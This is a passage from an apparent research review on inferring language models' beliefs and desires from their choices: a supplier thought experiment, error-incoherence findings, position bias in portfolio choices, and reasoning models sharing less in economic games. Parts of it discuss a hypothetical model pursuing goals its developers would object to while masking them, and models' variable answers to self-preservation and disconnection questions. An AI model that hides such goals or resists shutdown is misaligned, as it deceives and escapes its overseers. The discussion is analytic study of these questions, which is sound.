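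Testing the model at a single price can also miss a change in w. If reasoning raised w from 0.3 to 0.6, the model would pick Y at a gap of 20 both before and after. It is better to find the largest gap at which the model still picks Y, which is 25.5 when w is 0.3 and 51 when w is 0.6.

The main weakness of the test is that the added sentence may act as a hint. Mentioning coal suggests that the user cares about pollution, so the model may give pollution more weight. Suppose w is normally 0.1 in quick answers, but the sentence raises it to 0.3. The model will then pick Y, and the experimenter will wrongly conclude that longer reasoning changes only the model's beliefs.

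Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, found a problem of this kind in medical decisions. They asked four models for the probability that a patient had a certain condition and, in a separate conversation, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. They used the answers to estimate how strongly each model seemed to want to avoid a missed diagnosis, a false alarm and a deferral. They then added the true probability to the prompt. If this had affected only the model's beliefs, the estimates should have stayed the same, but they changed considerably. In some settings, the models had deferred almost every time but became more decisive when the prompt included a number.

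Yamin and colleagues also tried to predict how much the true probability would improve each model's decisions. When they updated the beliefs and kept the costs fixed, their predictions had a weak negative correlation (−0.26) with the actual improvements. When they updated the costs as well, the correlation was 0.75, although this is partly because they had estimated the new costs from the decisions they were trying to predict.

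Adding the model's own probability estimate, taken from the separate conversation, also changed the costs, which is surprising because the model could already report that number. The number may have acted as a hint that the user wanted a firm decision. The result could also be due to fragmentation, if the model could use its estimate to answer a question about probability but didn't use it to make a diagnosis. In that case, the original cost estimates were wrong because they were based on a belief that hadn't guided the decisions. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, but it does show that adding a probability to a prompt isn't a clean way to change a belief.

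The last column of the table provides a partial check. If the model already joins the facts whenever it reasons, stating them gives it no new information. If it still pays more for Y when the prompt includes the sentence, the sentence must be acting as a hint. The check doesn't measure how strong the hint is with reasoning off, when the model may depend more on cues from the prompt. An experimenter could also put the sentence among twenty routine details about the two suppliers, so that it stands out less, and see whether the highest price the model will accept for Y changes.

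Reasoning may also join facts that the experimenter didn't think to state. Suppose w is 0.1 throughout and the model, while reasoning, remembers the tax on coal. It will pick Y after reasoning but X when the prompt mentions only the coal, which is the pattern in the table for a change of values. Reading the chain of thought may reveal the tax, but a model can also use a fact it never writes down. A difference that remains after the prompt states a fact is therefore evidence of changed values only if we have good reason to rule out other beliefs as the cause.

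### Values that vary from row to row

Each row of the access tables described earlier contains a set of probabilities. Elga and Rayo suggest in a note that a fuller version of their theory would also give each row a value function, which specifies how good the agent finds each outcome. A mind could then have fragmented values as well as fragmented beliefs.

If longer reasoning changes only the model's beliefs about X, its rows for quick and reasoned choices have different probabilities but the same value of w. If reasoning also changes its values, w differs too. When runs vary in which facts they join, the table needs separate rows for reasoned runs that bring up the coal and those that don't. Stating the fact in the prompt is another condition that needs its own row. The test works if that row has the same probabilities as the reasoned row and the same values as the quick row. A hint invalidates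 the test by changing the values.

Letting values vary by row makes them harder to identify. If w must be the same in every row, a choice in any condition is evidence about w in all of them, so choices among labeled suppliers can reveal what the model wants even when it picks X without thinking. If w can differ between rows, the quick choice of X leaves w in its own row completely open. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids an extreme form of this problem by not letting a model's utility depend on the details of each case. Otherwise, one could explain any decision by claiming that the model valued whatever it chose. Elga and Rayo's requirement that a table be reasonably systematic likewise favors a single value function unless the choices clearly require more.

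Elga and Rayo also suggest filling each row with a set of probability-and-value pairs, to represent an agent whose probabilities and values are imprecise or indeterminate. Pairs record which probabilities fit with which values, and separate lists would lose that information. Suppose we know that the model gives Y a 0.1 probability of polluting, but we don't know what probability it gives X. From its choices at the two price gaps, we can then infer only that w, multiplied by the difference between the two probabilities, lies between 0.2 and 0.4. A probability of 0.95 for X fits with a w of 0.3, and a probability of 0.525 fits with a w of 0.6, since the product is 0.255 in both cases. But 0.95 doesn't fit with 0.6, because the model would then have picked Y at the wider gap too, and 0.525 doesn't fit with 0.3, because it would have picked X at the narrower one.

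A range of pairs may reflect the observer's ignorance or an indeterminate desire. After only two choices, the range mostly reflects ignorance, because offering more prices would narrow it. If the model's choices at gaps between 20 and 40 followed no stable pattern, even over many runs with all the relevant facts stated, there might be no precise w to find. Integration reduces this indeterminacy only if it makes the model's dispositions more regular, not if it merely gives us a more informative choice to observe.

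### Whether choices can separate belief from value

The test assumes that w is a desire and the probability of pollution is a belief, but the choices alone don't establish this. *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (2026) describes fitting simple models to language models' choices to estimate how much each attribute of the options affects those choices. The fitted models predicted new choices well. The paper presents the resulting priorities as belief-like, whereas the weight on pollution in the supplier example stands for a desire. A purchaser who believed that responsible companies avoid coal, and wanted to act as they do, might make the same choices as one who simply disliked pollution.

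Apart from asking, the usual way to find out what someone believes is to offer them bets. If the model would risk at most 19 to win 1 on the claim that X pollutes, it seems to give the claim a probability of 0.95. We could then work out w from its purchases. But a bet reveals a probability only if the winnings are worth the same to the bettor whether or not the event happens. When they aren't, decision theorists say the bettor has state-dependent utility.

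Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, gives the example of a political expert who believes that a certain candidate will win. She dreads this result so much that no amount of money would matter to her if it happened, and therefore she won't bet on it. Someone who infers her opinion from her bets will get it wrong.

Baccelli also discusses a surgeon, Mr. Smith, whose wife faces an operation that will either cure or kill her. In one version, he gives each outcome a probability of 0.5. He is neutral about risk if she lives, but would become so cautious after her death that a sum x would be worth only √x to him. We offer him two bets, one on her death and one on an event with a probability of 0.1 that can happen only if she lives. If each bet pays 100, the bet on the unlikely event is worth 10 to him and the bet on her death is worth 5, so he seems to find the unlikely event more probable.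 If each pays 9, the bets are worth 0.9 and 1.5, and he seems to find her death more probable.

In that case we can at least tell from the inconsistency that something is wrong, but in other cases there is no inconsistency to notice. For example, Mr. Smith might give his wife a one in three chance of surviving and value money half as much if she died (figures adapted from Baccelli 2019, *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*). A bet on her survival is then worth 1/3 of the prize to him, and a bet on her death is worth 2/3 of half the prize, which is also 1/3. He is indifferent between the bets whatever the prize, so we wrongly conclude that he thinks the two outcomes are equally likely.

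The general proof is short. Let p(s) be the probability an agent gives to a possible state of the world s, and let u(x) be the value of getting x. Now choose any other probabilities q(s), provided that neither set gives any state a probability of 0. Then

p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s) × u(x)].

If we replace the probabilities p with q and multiply the values in each state by p(s)/q(s), every option keeps the same expected utility, so the agent makes the same choices. For example, the supplier model might give X a 0.95 probability of polluting. It would make the same choices if it gave X a 0.5 probability of polluting and everything it values, including money, mattered 1.9 times as much if X pollutes and 0.1 times as much if X doesn't. We couldn't tell from any list of purchases and bets of this kind which description was correct.

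For a human purchaser we would dismiss the second description, because hardly anyone values money nineteen times as much when a supplier turns out to be dirty. We have less reason to rely on such assumptions with a language model. Yamin and colleagues point out that experimenters who elicit people's beliefs usually assume those people prefer more money to less, but that any particular utility function is hard to justify for a model. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by assigning the utility function and using tasks whose correct probabilities are known. This method can therefore separate mistaken beliefs from mistaken decisions, but it is not designed to find out what a model wants when nobody has told it what to value.

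One proposed solution is to consider how people would choose if the probabilities were different. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) derives both probabilities and state-dependent utilities by requiring a person's actual preferences to be consistent with her preferences under a hypothetical probability distribution. This resembles the stated-fact test. Suppose we tell the supplier model to assume that X has a 50% chance of polluting and Y a 10% chance, and it will pay up to 12 extra for Y. The difference is 40 percentage points, so 40w is 12 and w is 0.3. If it later reasons without any such instruction and will pay up to 25.5 extra, we can infer that it gives X a 95% chance of polluting, assuming it still gives Y 10%.

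The inference depends on w being the same in the hypothetical case as in the real one, and a hint would change that. According to *On the Determination of Subjective Probability by Choices*, the 1983 system also relies on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities and doesn't guarantee a unique answer, although a related system that Karni and Schmeidler proposed in 1981 does guarantee one. Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to use preferences that go beyond actual choices. He later qualified this, arguing that choices can reveal the beliefs of agents who follow certain rules other than maximizing expected utility, but that doesn't help with the supplier model, which does maximize it.

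The other solution is to get independent evidence of the model's beliefs, most simply by asking it. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues developed two tests of whether a reported probability could be the belief behind a model's decisions, without assuming what the model values. The first is whether the probability sums up all the model's information about the outcome, the condition mentioned earlier that strong models nearly meet. The second is whether, as the reported probability rises, the model shifts toward actions that are better if the event happens.

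Passing both checks doesn't prove that the reported probabilities are right. A model that understated all its high probabilities by a fixed rule would still pass if the rule kept them in the same order, because its reports would contain the same information and rise whenever its beliefs did. But an estimate of w would be wrong, since it depends on the actual numbers. Rough evidence about the probabilities can still narrow the estimate. If we know that the model gives Y a probability of 0.1 and X a probability between 0.8 and 0.95, its choices at the two price gaps imply that w is between 0.235 and 0.571. Without any bounds on the probability of X, we couldn't rule out a much higher w.

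Models seem to report their beliefs better than their values. Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief from its answers to many prompts about the same case, then used it to predict the remaining answers. For the best models, a single stated probability predicted an answer over 90% as well as all the other answers together did. By contrast, when Yamin and colleagues asked models to state the costs they assigned to medical errors, the stated costs matched only 24–58% of the models' decisions. Costs estimated from the decisions matched 61–82%, though being fitted to those decisions gave them an advantage. The two studies used different models and tasks, but together they suggest asking a model what it believes and inferring what it wants from what it does.

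### Whose desire it is

If a model chooses differently with and without reasoning, we might attribute the desire to the model in one of these conditions or to its whole pattern of behavior. Elga and Rayo face the same question about belief. The stumped crossword solver has one row in which "dreamt" probably ends in MT and another in which it probably doesn't. If a high probability in any one row were enough for confidence, she would be confident both that "dreamt" ends in MT and that it doesn't. If confidence required a high probability in every row, she wouldn't be confident that it ends in MT, although she knows how to spell it.

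They propose that we ascribe a whole family of beliefs and desires to an agent when it predicts behavior similar enough to what her access table predicts, given a suitable value function. The rule fits the supplier model well if w is 0.3 in every row. We can say the model dislikes pollution enough to pay about 25 extra for Y and knows the facts about X, but doesn't connect the two when it answers immediately. This description predicts its choices in both conditions, so the whole pattern of choices supports attributing the desire, even though the quick choice of X doesn't show it.

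If w is 0.1 in one row and 0.3 in the other, no single desire predicts the model's behavior as well as the two rows do. Elga and Rayo describe a witness who confidently picks thin, bearded men out of lineups but helps a police artist draw a fat man without a beard. Calling her confused doesn't distinguish her from a second witness who picks beardless men and describes a bearded one. Similarly, "conflicted about pollution" would describe both a model that cares more after reasoning and one that cares less. An accurate attribution has to specify the condition, for example that the model would pay 8.5 extra for Y when it answers immediately with the fact in front of it, and 25.5 extra after reasoning.

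The rule doesn't specify how similar the predictions have to be. It also needs a value function to start from, so we can use it to describe the desires of an agent whose table we already have, but not to discover w. Elga and Rayo leave open whether each agent has one correct table or whether a table is a model that we should judge by its usefulness. If it is a model, the best attribution may depend on what we want to predict.

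Of the belief and desire that explain a choice, one may also belong to the model and the other to an instance, meaning the model with a particular context. Smolin and Wilder tested whether beliefs belong to the model or the instance. They found that answers given after one chain of thought usually helped predict answers given after another chain about the same case, but that answers given after the same chain were generally better predictors. Beliefs therefore seem to belong partly to the model and partly to the instance. In the supplier example, the belief that X pollutes might exist only in runs where the coal comes up, while the desire to avoid pollution is the same in every run. It would then be reasonable to attribute the belief to the instance and the desire to the model.

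Reasoning gives the model better information about X, but this is no reason to treat the values in the reasoned row as more truly the model's own. If w does differ between rows, a company that wants to predict the model's purchases should use the row that matches how it runs the model. If the company switches reasoning off to save money, it should expect the model to buy from X whenever X is cheaper, unless the prompt mentions the coal.

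## Whether choices become steadier with more reasoning

Choices are steady if they stay the same over repeated runs and equivalent wordings of the question. A model choosing a supplier isn't steady if it buys from Y only in the 60% of runs where it recalls the coal. Longer reasoning could make its choices steadier by bringing up the coal every time. It could also make them less steady, because a longer chain gives two runs more chances to diverge. Much of the evidence is about mistakes on questions with a right answer, and less is about preferences.

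### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems tend to fail by making the same mistake every time or by making different ones. They were interested in safety, because a system that consistently pursues the wrong goal calls for different precautions from one that fails unpredictably. They ran each model on the same question many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

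error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. Error-incoherence is the variance summed over all the questions in a set, divided by the error summed over the same questions. It is 0 if the model makes the same mistakes on every run, and 1 if all its error comes from variation between runs.

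Hägele and colleagues kept each model fixed and applied this formula to the variation that comes from picking tokens at random. Statisticians usually apply it to the variation that comes from retraining a model on different data. On two multiple-choice tests, Hägele and colleagues also used ten different sets of sample questions at the start of the prompt, with three runs each. The variance on those tests therefore includes some sensitivity to context as well as chance.

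Error can fall while error-incoherence rises. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a run scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. The table compares a model that is wrong in 80% of runs with an improved version that is wrong in 20%.

| Runs that are wrong | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.8 |

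Both versions give their more common answer in 80% of runs, so their answers are equally steady. But the improved version makes a quarter as many mistakes, so its error-incoherence is four times as high. To find out whether choices have become steadier, we have to look at the variance itself, not only its share of the error.

A model can also answer consistently without favoring any option. For the Claude and OpenAI models, the main multiple-choice results come from prompts that asked for a probability for each option instead of a single choice. A model that gave each of two options 50% on every run would have a variance of 0, and all its error would count as bias, even though it favored neither option.

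### Long runs and large budgets

Hägele and colleagues ran their experiments in the summer of 2025 on Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Qwen3. The models answered questions about science, general knowledge and AI safety. Sonnet 4 and the two OpenAI models also had to fix bugs in real software, and automatic tests checked each attempt. On the software tasks, a model has high variance if it passes different tests on different runs.

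Error-incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average. The models also got more of these questions wrong, so the cause could be difficulty rather than length, as the paper acknowledges. Some critics consider the result trivial because anyone makes more mistakes on harder tasks. But a model could have made the same mistake on every run of a hard question, and these models tended not to.

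In a second comparison, Hägele and colleagues used the natural variation in length among runs on the same question. They split each question's runs at the median length into a longer and a shorter group. For the software tasks, they measured length by the model's actions instead of its tokens. Error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer runs, although average accuracy was about the same in both groups.

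Two groups of runs can be equally accurate but differ in error-incoherence if their mistakes differ. Suppose a question has four options, and both the short and the long runs choose the right one 40% of the time. Using squared errors, error-incoherence is 0.4 for the short runs if their wrong answers are all the same, and 0.6 for the long runs if their wrong answers are evenly divided among the three wrong options.

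Like other comparisons of natural length, this one doesn't show that longer thinking causes the scatter, which could instead come from the questions. Suppose one wrong option looks right at first glance, while the other two seem plausible only after a long argument. Wrong answers from short runs will then mostly agree with each other, and those from long runs won't, whichever model does the reasoning. The result is more useful as a warning sign, because when a model reasons for unusually long and gets a question wrong, another run is less likely to repeat the mistake.

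Raising the reasoning budget, by contrast, improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. Hägele and colleagues used the low, medium and high settings of the OpenAI models and gave Sonnet 4 between about 1,000 and 16,000 tokens. If the total error and the variance's share of it both fall, the variance must fall too, so a larger budget probably made answers a little steadier for the models other than Sonnet 4.

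These two results are compatible. The students who take longest over an exam question may be the ones who don't understand it, but giving everyone more time can still help. The effect of the budget was much smaller than the difference between naturally long and short runs, so simply comparing long answers with short ones would be a misleading way to judge what a larger budget does.

The paper suggests that larger budgets help because they give a model more room to notice and correct its mistakes, but the evidence for this is thin. Hägele and colleagues counted how often "Wait" appeared in Qwen3's chains of thought, as a rough sign that the model was reconsidering. They found no clear relationship with error-incoherence on the science questions. On the general knowledge questions, a higher rate of "Wait" was associated with more error-incoherence. The count is a poor measure of successful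 correction, because models may produce "Wait" most often when they are having difficulty.

Averaging several answers has a more predictable effect. If the runs are independent, the average of E answers has the same bias as a single answer but 1/E of the variance. With a squared bias of 0.04 and a variance of 0.16, as in the second row of the table, averaging four answers reduces the variance to 0.04 and error-incoherence from 0.8 to 0.5. Averaging sixteen reduces the variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence to 0.2. Hägele and colleagues confirmed the pattern by collecting 320 answers from o4-mini to each science question and averaging them in groups of up to 32.

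Averaging many runs gives a steadier choice without making each run more reliable. If the company asked the supplier model a hundred times and followed the majority, it would nearly always buy from Y, but the model would still fail to connect X with coal in 40% of its chains of thought. Averaging is also impractical for many actions, because a system that has placed an order or deleted a file can't go back and try again.

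Larger models do not reliably make steadier mistakes. Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters, error-incoherence fell with size on easy general knowledge questions. On the hardest questions, it stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, but Llama 3 was an exception on the hardest questions. Reasoning length predicted Qwen3's error-incoherence better than size did.

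### What the measure can and cannot support

Critics objected to calling this quantity "incoherence". A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would score 0, while a nearly perfect model whose rare mistakes were random would score close to 1. The second model could still pursue a goal very effectively over a long period, which is what people usually mean by coherence. In their summary, Hägele and colleagues use the narrower term "error incoherence", which they say describes what a model's errors look like, not how often they happen.

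Variation in choices isn't always a fault, because it can serve a steady aim. A good rock-paper-scissors player chooses at random because an opponent can exploit any pattern. A person who asks a model for ten story ideas wants ten different ones.

The broader dispute is about what the results imply for future systems. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. A reasonable argument for this is that a capable system with the wrong goal would usually have a best way to pursue it, so it should tend to fail in the same way each time. If failures mostly vary from one attempt to the next, that is some evidence against such a goal.

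But answers to science questions are weak evidence about a system's goals. A system that wanted something its developers would object to might have no reason to answer a chemistry question wrongly. It could get nearly every question right apart from a few random slips, so its error would be mostly variance. A small model may also get a question wrong every time because it can't do the necessary steps, so a consistent mistake doesn't imply a bad goal.

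Hägele and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They define bias only relative to a target, such as a correct answer or a passed test, so their method reveals little about open-ended or hidden goals. They did not investigate why longer reasoning goes with more scattered errors. They believe their tasks involved no serious mismatch between what training rewarded and what the developers intended. They worry that where there is such a mismatch, consistent errors could come to dominate as models improve.

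### From mistakes to desires

Mistakes are weak evidence of what someone wants. A woman who runs to platform 3 every morning when her train leaves from platform 5 has an error-incoherence of 0. Another passenger, who runs to a different wrong platform each morning, has a high error-incoherence. Both want to catch their trains. They differ in what they believe, since the first may be relying on an old timetable and the second may be guessing. Similarly, a model that gives three different wrong answers to a physics question may be trying to answer correctly every time.

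One of the paper's experiments shows that a system can have a clear aim and still behave erratically. Hägele and colleagues trained small transformers to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models grew from about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, their average endpoint approached the lowest point faster than the scatter of the endpoints shrank. Error-incoherence therefore rose, even though an observer would have found it increasingly easy to tell where the models were heading.

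Unlike in the other experiments, the variance here came from 4,096 different starting points and not from repeated runs, because the models always picked their most probable token. It measured how reliably a model could reach the same goal from different places, which is closer to what we need to know about a desire than whether the model's answers to one question vary. But these were toy models, and their trainers had chosen the goal.

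The open-ended safety questions come closer to the desires of real language models. Hägele and colleagues took multiple-choice questions about topics such as self-preservation and accepting changes to training objectives, and removed the answer options. No fact determines how a model should answer these questions, so variation can't be explained by trouble finding the right answer. They collected 30 answers to each question, left out the reasoning that came before them, and used another model to turn each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then measured how far the lists were from their average.

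The models' answers generally varied more on questions they reasoned about for longer. But this compares different questions, and a contentious or vague question may lead a model both to reason longer and to give more varied answers. The measure of variation is also affected by wording and detail, so two answers that reach the same decision for different reasons count as different. A model's statements about what it would do are also weaker evidence of what it wants than its actions are.

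One multiple-choice example avoids the problem of wording. Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4 a question about being disconnected, and it switched between the two options on almost every run. They chose the example because it was among the most variable in the set, so it isn't typical. The model might have switched because it considered different things on different runs, as with the coal, or because it weighed the same things differently. It might also have been close to indifferent, like a purchaser whose w is 0.24 and who prefers Y only when w is above 0.235. A slight disturbance would then reverse the choice, however stable w was. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would have to vary the stakes, as with the price gap between the suppliers.

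### Longer lists of arguments

Nair and Wang (2025), in *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, studied language models' preferences among values such as honesty and privacy. They tested models with 7–9 billion parameters from five families on moral dilemmas, such as whether to confront a close friend who keeps taking advantage of one's hospitality. The models had to write 5, 10 or 20 arguments, starting with those that appealed to the values they preferred most. GPT-4o labeled each argument with values from a list of 301, and the researchers treated values that tended to appear earlier as more important to the model.

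The preferences from 10 and 20 arguments agreed more closely with each other than with those from 5. We would expect this if a model's preferences settled as it considered more arguments. The pattern was clearer for 1,360 everyday dilemmas than for 63 survey questions about public issues such as crime and automation.

We would also expect it if the preferences never changed and longer lists simply measured them better. Suppose the random noise in one argument has ten times the variance of the real differences between values, and that the noise averages out as arguments accumulate. The correlation between the preferences from lists of j and k arguments is then

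1/√((1 + 10/j)(1 + 10/k)).

Agreement is 0.41 between lists of 5 and 10, 0.47 between lists of 5 and 20, and 0.58 between lists of 10 and 20. The longer lists agree best, but the results still haven't settled. The weaker agreement on the survey questions could have a similar cause, because 63 questions provide much less data than 1,360 dilemmas.

Nair and Wang also compared repeated answers of the same length, using ten samples of the ten-argument answers. Doing this at every length would help show how much of the disagreement was noise. Even then, the study would not test the reasoning budget, because the arguments were the answer itself, not reasoning before a choice. When the models had to make short decisions about the same dilemmas, the preferences implied by those decisions correlated only weakly with those from the lists. A model can therefore rank values similarly in two long answers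 without following that ranking when it chooses.

### Steady choices between investments

Choices between investments are a more direct test, because a higher return often comes with a higher risk and no calculation can determine which matters more. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, offered twelve models pairs of portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of how widely the return is likely to vary. In the main experiments, the models had to reply with a single letter, without reasoning first.

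Buchanan and Foster assumed that the value of a portfolio to a model is

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ is the standard deviation, both in percent. The number β measures aversion to risk. With two portfolios in a given order, the odds of picking the first are then

e^(α + κ(V₁ − V₂)) to 1.

The number κ measures how sharply the model's choices respond to a difference in value. If κ is large, the model nearly always picks the portfolio it values more, unless the two are very close in value. The number α is the model's position bias, which is positive if the model favors whichever portfolio comes first.

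Without reasoning, the models looked consistent in some ways. All twelve favored a portfolio with higher return and lower risk over one that was worse on both. Their preferences were also mostly transitive. When a model preferred one portfolio to a second and the second to a third, it preferred the first to the third in at least 86% of cases.

The order of the options affected the models' choices when the options were closer in value. Buchanan and Foster showed seven of the models each pair of portfolios in both orders. When one portfolio was better on both return and risk, the models always picked it. When a higher return came with a higher risk, they picked the same position in both orders 14% of the time, switching portfolios as a result. This rose to 42% for pairs that the model valued about equally.

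Adding an irrelevant third portfolio, worse than both of the others, also changed every model's odds of choosing one of the original two over the other. A chain of thought doesn't necessarily remove this kind of sensitivity. In *Inclusion-of-Thoughts*, Ghasemi Madani, Han and colleagues (2026) had models reason about multiple-choice questions, pick the two options they found most plausible, and then choose between them. This raised Olmo-2-7B's accuracy on a set of elementary science questions from 80.8% to 84.2%. They call the problem they were correcting "preference instability", but the questions have right answers, so the instability is in what the model takes to be true, not in what it wants.

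In a smaller experiment, Buchanan and Foster asked four of their models to explain their reasoning before choosing a portfolio. The table gives the estimates without and then with reasoning.

| Model | Position bias (α) | Sharpness (κ) | Risk aversion (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.172 → 2.628 | 0.039 → 0.182 | 0.0091 → 0.0050 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.384 → 1.520 | 0.098 → 0.237 | 0.0114 → 0.0065 |
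| Gemma 2 9B | 0.717 → 2.134 | 0.249 → 0.260 | 0.0079 → 0.0097 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.305 → −1.141 | 0.311 → 0.608 | 0.0031 → 0.0039 |

Reasoning made all four models respond more sharply to differences in value, though the effect was slight in Gemma 2. It also made the position bias larger in all four, and Qwen3 switched from favoring the first position to favoring the second. Buchanan and Foster suggest that the models' reasoning may have rationalized the bias instead of correcting it.

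Reasoning made position more important relative to the portfolios themselves, so the position bias did not grow only because reasoning strengthened every influence on the choice. Dividing α by κ expresses the bias in units of value, each worth roughly one percentage point of return. For Llama, coming first was worth about 4.5 points without reasoning and 14.4 with it. The figure rose from 3.9 to 6.4 for Ministral and from 2.9 to 8.2 for Gemma. For Qwen3, it went from 1.0 in favor of the first position to 1.9 in favor of the second.

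For example, suppose a safer portfolio has a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 20%, and a riskier one has a return of 14% and a standard deviation of 35%. The estimates for Llama imply the following probabilities for a choice between them.

| | Picks the first if it is the safer one | Picks the first if it is the riskier one |
|---|---|---|
| Without reasoning | 55% | 53% |
| With reasoning | 89% | 96% |

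Without reasoning, Llama's choice is close to a coin toss. With reasoning, it makes the same choice in about nine out of ten runs or more, but swapping the order of the portfolios reverses that choice. An experimenter who always listed the safer portfolio first would conclude that the model strongly preferred safety, and would conclude the opposite if the riskier one always came first. These figures are rough because they are calculated from the average position bias, which varied between pairs.

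A model's choices can therefore become steadier across repeated runs of the same prompt while becoming less steady across equivalent presentations of the same portfolios. Only the second kind of steadiness would show that the model was responding to the portfolios. A model that makes the same choice on every run may have a stable desire or just a habit of picking the first option, and we can't determine which by running the same prompt more times.

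How far this result extends is uncertain. The four models are small, and Buchanan and Foster prompted them to reason, whereas developers train newer reasoning models to do so at length. The comparison has no margins of error. Qwen3's estimate without reasoning also depends heavily on which portfolios it is offered. It was 0.305 for the pairs in the main design but −0.969 for randomly selected pairs, so the model's apparent switch from the first position to the second may be weak evidence about the effect of reasoning. The growth in the other three models is more convincing, because their estimates without reasoning were similar for both sets of pairs.

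Models can also become steadier without any reasoning. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B to choose as though its β were 0.0001, and another as though it were 0.0045. Both copies still answered with a single letter. On pairs that were not in the training data, Buchanan and Foster estimated β at 0.000087 and 0.00456. When the two portfolios in a pair were identical, the models chose each position almost equally often. In this case the steady choices did reflect a stable attitude to risk, which came from the training.

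Reasoning lowered the estimate of risk aversion, β, by over 40% in Llama and Ministral and raised it by about a quarter in Gemma and Qwen3. Changing the wording of the prompt could have at least as large an effect. Without reasoning, Llama's β was 0.0091 with the original prompt, 0.0058 with a slightly different wording and 0.0002 when the prompt set out the same figures more compactly. Llama's β with reasoning, 0.0050, falls within this range. Ministral's also falls within its own range across wordings, while Gemma's and Qwen3's are somewhat above theirs. An experimenter should therefore check how much wording alone changes a model's β before concluding that reasoning has changed what the model wants.

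## Whether reasoning changes what a model appears to want

If the supplier model usually picks X when it answers immediately but usually picks Y after reasoning, its usual choice has changed, whether or not it has become steadier. Researchers have looked for such changes in games about sharing, questions about being switched off, and moral dilemmas. In each case, the model might have used a fact or consequence that its quick answer didn't, or it might have given weight to something new.

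### Games about sharing

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) tested GPT-4o on a public goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and either keeps them or contributes them to a common pool, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally among the four. A player who contributes gets back only 50 of her 100 points, so she finishes 50 points poorer than if she had kept them, whatever the others do. But if all four contribute, each finishes with 200 points, compared with 100 if nobody does.

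GPT-4o contributed 96% of the time when it answered in a single step and 33% of the time after writing 15 steps of reasoning. Most of the drop came in the first five or six steps, and further steps made little difference.

Suppose GPT-4o values a point for another player *a* times as much as a point of its own. If it contributes, it loses 50 points and the others gain 150 in total, so contributing is worthwhile if 150*a* > 50, or *a* > 1/3. A model that hasn't worked this out might contribute at any value of *a*, perhaps because contributing sounds decent. If *a* was 0.2 all along, working out the consequences would be enough to make the model keep its points. But we would see the same change if reasoning had lowered *a* from 0.5 to 0.2.

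Li and Shirado describe a five-step chain of reasoning in which GPT-4o first clarified the objective, then analyzed the consequences of contributing its points and of keeping them, and compared the two. The last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest", which nothing in the prompt had asked for. The middle steps could have brought in a consequence the model would otherwise have missed, and the last step gave weight to the model's own earnings. Both were in the same chain, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

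The stated-fact test from the supplier example could help separate them. The model's reasoning would be off, and the prompt would state that contributing leaves the model with 50 fewer points and each of the others with 50 more. If GPT-4o then contributed about a third of the time, a missed consequence would explain most of the change. The prompt should state both the loss and the gain, because mentioning only the loss would suggest that the model ought to protect its own points.

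Li and Shirado's dictator game comes close to meeting this condition. The model has 100 points and decides how many to give to a partner who has none. The prompt explains that the partner gets what the model gives and that the model keeps the rest, so the model doesn't have to work out the consequences. Claude 3.7 Sonnet still gave an average of 32 points with extended thinking on, compared with 41 with it off. This looks more like a change in how much weight the model gave to each outcome than the result of noticing a new consequence, although the reasoning could have brought in other beliefs, such as how people usually play the game.

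The table compares four pairs of models, each with one model without reasoning and one with it, using 100 runs of each game. In this version of the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players either keeps 100 points or gives them to the other, who receives double.

| Without → with reasoning | Dictator game: average points given | Prisoner's dilemma: runs in which it gave | Public goods game: runs in which it contributed |
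|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 50 → 42 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 47 → 30 | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 49 → 28 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off → on | 41 → 32 | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

Claude is the only model the experiment compares with itself. The models in the other pairs also differ in training, which may account for much of the contrast between them. Claude's results would fit a modest fall in *a*. Each point given in the dictator game brings the partner one point, while each point lost by contributing to the pool brings the others three. A slightly less generous player might therefore give less in the dictator game and still contribute to the pool.

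Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, also found that reasoning models contributed less than ordinary ones. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, with 20 tokens each per round. In every round, each copy chose between a group whose members could pay to reward or punish one another and a group whose members could not. Four ordinary models contributed 13.7–18.7 tokens on average, compared with 5.4 for o1-mini and 9.2 for o1-preview.

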